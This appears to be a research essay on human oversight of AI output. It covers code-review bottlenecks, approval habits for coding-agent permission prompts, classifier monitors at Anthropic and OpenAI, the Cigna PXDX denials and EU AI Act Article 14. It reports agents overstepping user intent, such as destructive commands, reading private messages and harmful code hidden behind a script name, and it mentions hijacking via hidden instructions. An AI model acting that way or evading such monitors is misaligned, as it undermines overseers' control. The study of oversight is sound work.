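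Limiting submissions also preserves reviewers' power to refuse changes, provided unreviewed changes stay out. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, caps the review time used in each period. It includes a proof that if demand keeps growing at a steady rate, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of submissions admitted falls towards zero. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 changes a week, and submissions start at 100 a week and double every year. After five years, reviewers would see about 3% of them. The rule that picks this 3% would then do most of the selecting, as an automatic filter does for the shop manager's shortlist.

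A reviewer who spends less time on each change can still reject it, but she has less evidence on which to do so. In the queueing model of *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer whose attention is scarce does best by letting more low- and medium-risk drafts through unchecked and examining even the risky ones less thoroughly. Missed errors create extra work later, which can lengthen the queue again.

In the simpler model above, this would rarely be enough to discourage haste. If a reviewer who is busy 94% of the time halves her review time, she is busy only 47% of the time. Half of the changes she reviewed would have to come back to make her as busy as before. The rise in silent approvals at the company fits this pattern, and approving quickly may become a habit.

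When software approves a change on its own, no person has the chance to refuse it. People still decide which changes need human review, so some of their control moves from individual decisions to the rules. Software that only comments leaves the decision with a person, but it doesn't reduce the number of decisions people have to make. The company used both kinds of software, and began approving some changes automatically late in the period.

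METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers of open-source projects would refuse many AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, which is some evidence of what human refusal adds (METR, 2026). The maintainers' verdicts are an imperfect standard, since they accepted only 68% of the reference solutions, and METR adjusted its results for this. METR also notes that the AI systems had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. AI reviewers might catch some of what the tests missed, because their reading covers more than automated tests do.

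### What the revert rate can show

Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. They should have become more common if weaker review had let many more faults through. Perhaps quality held up because developers were using better tools and AI reviewers caught most of what people used to catch. Or people may not have found the faults yet.

He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer's reverts had grown 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold, so reverts had fallen by about a fifth as a share of pull requests. A delay in finding faults could produce a fall of this size. Suppose output triples over a year at a steady rate and people always take three months to find a fault. This month's reverts undo changes from a time when output was 24% lower, so the share of reverts is 24% lower than it would be without the delay, even if the share of faulty changes stays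 the same. People could also miss more faults because they read less of the code. If the share of faulty changes rose by half and people found a third fewer of the faults, the share of reverts would not change.

Developers often fix a fault instead of reverting the change, so the researchers also looked at what developers did next. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, the developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. The check misses faults that somebody else fixed or that were found later. Bug fixes per developer did grow 2.6-fold, faster than other work, but without records of the bugs, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

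They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out harms that appear more slowly. That interpretation seems right for faults that break the software. A flat revert rate is almost no reassurance about a fault like the shop's, where a pipeline wears customers out, because nobody reverts a change that appears to work.

### Much more code, a few more releases

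In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output through to the software that developers released. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools increased commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. The table shows the effect of the first two generations separately.

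| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. With the values that best fit the autocomplete figures, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59% if human effort stayed the same. They describe the model as highly stylized. Some of the gap may also exist because one release can contain any number of changes.

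Human bottlenecks of this kind limit how much software is released, but they don't necessarily make it better. An app that a developer hasn't got round to testing stays unreleased, just like one the developer tested and rejected. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. The share that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people just hadn't found them.

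In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises companies to find where people spend too much time and see how AI can help. Code review was one such place at the company studied by He and colleagues, so following this advice could mean giving up some of the human veto to release more software.

### One change or several rivals

The shop's manager would face the same queue if several automated searches kept sending her finished pipelines to approve one at a time. She would have the same options, and the easiest would again be to review each pipeline less closely or let another system decide.

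Unlike a code reviewer, a manager who picks from a shortlist of five has no more to read when the search gets longer. Her share of the selection shrinks, but no backlog builds up as a sign of this.

Code changes also accumulate, whereas a manager uses only one of several rival pipelines. Refusing a pull request loses or delays work that somebody wanted, but a manager who turns down four pipelines out of five still has one to use. This may be part of why reviewers refuse so little. Authors probably abandoned some of the unmerged pull requests themselves, but even if reviewers had refused them all, accepting 85% of changes would shift the results by only 0.23 bits per decision, compared with 2.3 bits for a free choice among five.

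But the reviewer can ask for a specific change instead of only accepting or refusing. She sees exactly which lines were edited, often in code she already knows, whereas two rival pipelines may differ in every component. The manager might therefore need much longer for each decision than the reviewer does.

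## Approval prompts in coding agents and the habit of saying yes

Many developers now approve the steps an AI system takes to change code, as well as reviewing the finished change. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run commands on a computer. When the model proposes a command, the software displays it and waits for the developer to approve it, refuse it, or allow all commands of that kind without further prompts. If the developer approves, the software runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then proposes the next step.

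Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally needed approval by default for every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A developer could face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

The text of a command often reveals little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file setup.py contains. The paper examines 290 reports about agents and files, and weak review by users was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do.

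### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. The two figures may not show a trend, because Anthropic doesn't explain in either post how it chose the prompts it counted.

The figures also leave out commands that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any program in Python or another language, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

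Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but a careful reviewer could reach the same figure if nearly all the commands were safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reviewer at OpenAI. This AI agent judges when Codex, the company's coding agent, may act outside its sandbox, a closed-off area where its actions can do little harm. It approves about 99% of these requests, a higher share than people do, yet in tests it refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. To learn whether people are paying attention, researchers therefore have to show them requests they should refuse.

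### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

For a coding study that Anthropic published in August, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

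Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automatic classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
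| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. Perhaps some commands were harder for both to recognize as dangerous. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

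Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers, because each saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared, and people who click quickly may have been more common among those who got past 50 prompts. Fatigue during the session can't explain why about 83% approved the command early on. Those testers may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, misunderstood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

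Anthropic makes the classifier that did better in the comparison, which it published to explain why it was making that classifier the default. The testers had nothing of their own at risk. Each person was tested only once, so the results can't show whether a few people are always careful or everyone is careful occasionally. Most ordinary prompts are safe, so approving without reading usually does no harm, and a miss rate of 86.4% doesn't mean that most sessions end badly.

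Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the harm. Because users had chosen their own mode, differences between users or tasks may explain part of the gap.

In March, the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped while Anthropic's employees were using it. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

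In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the August announcement, Willison (2026) fully accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. The announcement also reported that none of 720 attempts to hijack the newest Claude models through hidden instructions had succeeded with the classifier on, a result for which Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

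### Tests outside Anthropic

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have repeated the experiment with the testers. The closest independent tests used different tasks, and people refused far more of the bad requests.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond its instructions, for example by reading private messages. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

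| Test | People in this comparison | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players in over 40,000 games | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 people with a plain prompt | 50% | 45.0% |

People who keep meeting bad requests may stay more alert, which would help explain the difference, though Yan's experiment gives this idea little support. In another version, an AI model handled eight of the safe actions, leaving participants with ten requests, seven of them bad. They still blocked only 53.9% of the bad actions. Perhaps 18 prompts were too few to tire anyone. The game's players also knew they were looking for threats, which gave them another advantage over Anthropic's testers.

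The game also gives some idea of which commands are hard to judge. Players missed obviously destructive commands 11.7% of the time, but they missed three commands that hid harmful code behind a familiar script name 52.5% of the time, even though the agent's log showed the code just above the prompt. They also blocked many safe commands. For example, 45% refused to let the agent clear old build files, a routine step. The game's author says it is not an academic study, but with 409,000 decisions, these differences are too large to be chance.

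### Three per cent of commands and 39% of plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic sees this as evidence that people examine plans more closely, but plans may also contain more that people don't want.

A gap of this size could arise solely because a plan covers many steps. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of being something the user doesn't want, and she always notices. If she reviews one step at a time, she refuses 3% of them. If she reviews plans with 16 independent steps, she rejects 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, although she is no more careful. Rejecting a plan is also easy, because no work has been done yet and she can say what she wants instead.

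A survey of 203 developers supports both explanations. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that developers most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in over a risky or destructive command. A plan is more likely than a single command to reveal a misunderstanding. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, likewise recommends that software distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach.

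But Wu and colleagues found that developers who say they review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions closely. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Users reject 39% of plans overall. If they reject unwanted plans more often than good ones, they must reject at least 39% of the unwanted ones, whereas the testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. So people probably look harder at plans than at commands. However, noticing that a plan isn't what you asked for may be much easier than noticing that a command is dangerous, and the two figures come from different groups of people.

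To measure how carefully users review plans and commands, Anthropic could have independent experts grade a random sample, including those that users approved. If users reject 3% of commands, they might be catching every unwanted one if the experts find that 3% are unwanted, but at most 30% of them if the experts find 10%. Researchers could also plant the same fault, such as deleting a database, in a plan for some people and in a single command for others, then compare how many refuse it. Measuring how long people take to answer would also help, though people who approve slowly aren't always being careful.

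### Claim denials at 1.2 seconds each

Habitual approval also happens outside software, and approving a machine's output can mean denying a person's claim. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported on PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors signed off the denials. According to Becker's summary of the findings, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, the doctors could deny a claim without opening the patient's file. They denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials at a time took ten seconds.

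Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. This may well be true of the approvals, but it doesn't explain what a doctor's signature added to a denial.

Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. In the joint scheduling report in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna* (2025), they say Cigna's doctors used PXDX to deny thousands of claims without meaningful medical review. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025. He dismissed the claims for denial of benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial)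 win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment.

The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the joint stipulation in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), and the parties had agreed to share witness interviews with a second class action in Connecticut.

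A developer can sometimes tell within minutes that she approved the wrong command. At Cigna, a wrong denial harmed the patient, and the doctor might never learn of the mistake unless the patient appealed.

### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on what a system produces. Another article requires the organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

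Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have confirmed it separately. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each independently caught 13.6% of them, together they would catch about 25%.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The list doesn't include ordinary coding agents or a shop's customer e-mails.

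Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and awareness may not be enough to make them careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers were self-reported, and knowing about incidents isn't the same as knowing one's own bias, but nothing in these results suggests that a warning alone would change the habit.

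### Fewer prompts and better ones

The most obvious remedy for habitual approval is to ask less often. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted somebody. With an AI reviewer, 713 went ahead, the agent found a safer route for four, and three reached a person. Trębacz and colleagues didn't test whether people examined those three more carefully than they would have examined all 720.

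Anthropic's classifier removes most prompts in a similar way. It is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. Anthropic found that the classifier was worse at catching overstepping when it was also given the agent's messages and command output. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the classifier by default. Manual prompts return if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Developers on these settings are therefore mostly on the loop, and the classifier has the veto over individual commands.

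Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Some participants set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
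| AI model allows some actions and passes on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets standing rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most of the overreaching actions. They approved 67% of those, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action from the start. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already handled the risk. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group.

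Giving users better evidence in each prompt looks more promising. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a request could look harmless but break a restriction because of what the agent had done earlier. For instance, a user might have allowed only summary totals to go to an auditor, while the attached file contained the raw invoices. People who saw a plain prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Approvals fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the original restriction and a log of earlier steps. They were lowest, at 24.2%, when the prompt combined these same facts into a short statement of what the action would do.

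Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gain from the last step, from the log to the short statement, might be due to chance, since only 20 people used each version. The better prompts also took longer to answer. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth version and 16 with the plain prompt, so 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes instead of 27. As with code review, people short of time may read less. Approvals of safe requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

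The monitoring software behind the fourth version could also block actions by itself. In a separate test without people, automatic blocking cut the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Results like this tempt developers to drop the human decision altogether, as they tempted Anthropic.

None of these experiments tested whether having to give a reason for approving makes people more careful. For example, the shop's manager might have to write "read 60 replies, none asked for needless photographs" before a pipeline could go live. That would be hard to write honestly without reading the replies, but she could also get used to typing "looks fine", especially if nobody read her reasons.

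Planted faults would at least show whether the manager looks. Anthropic used them to measure attention, but each tester saw only one, so its study couldn't show whether people improve after missing one. Suppose the shop adds ten pipelines with known faults to the manager's reviews over a year, while ensuring that none can reach customers. If she notices 90% of such faults, she has a 99% chance of catching at least seven of the ten, but if she notices only 13.6%, the chance is less than one in 10,000. Ten tests would therefore be enough to tell whether her veto works or she approves pipelines out of habit, though only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.
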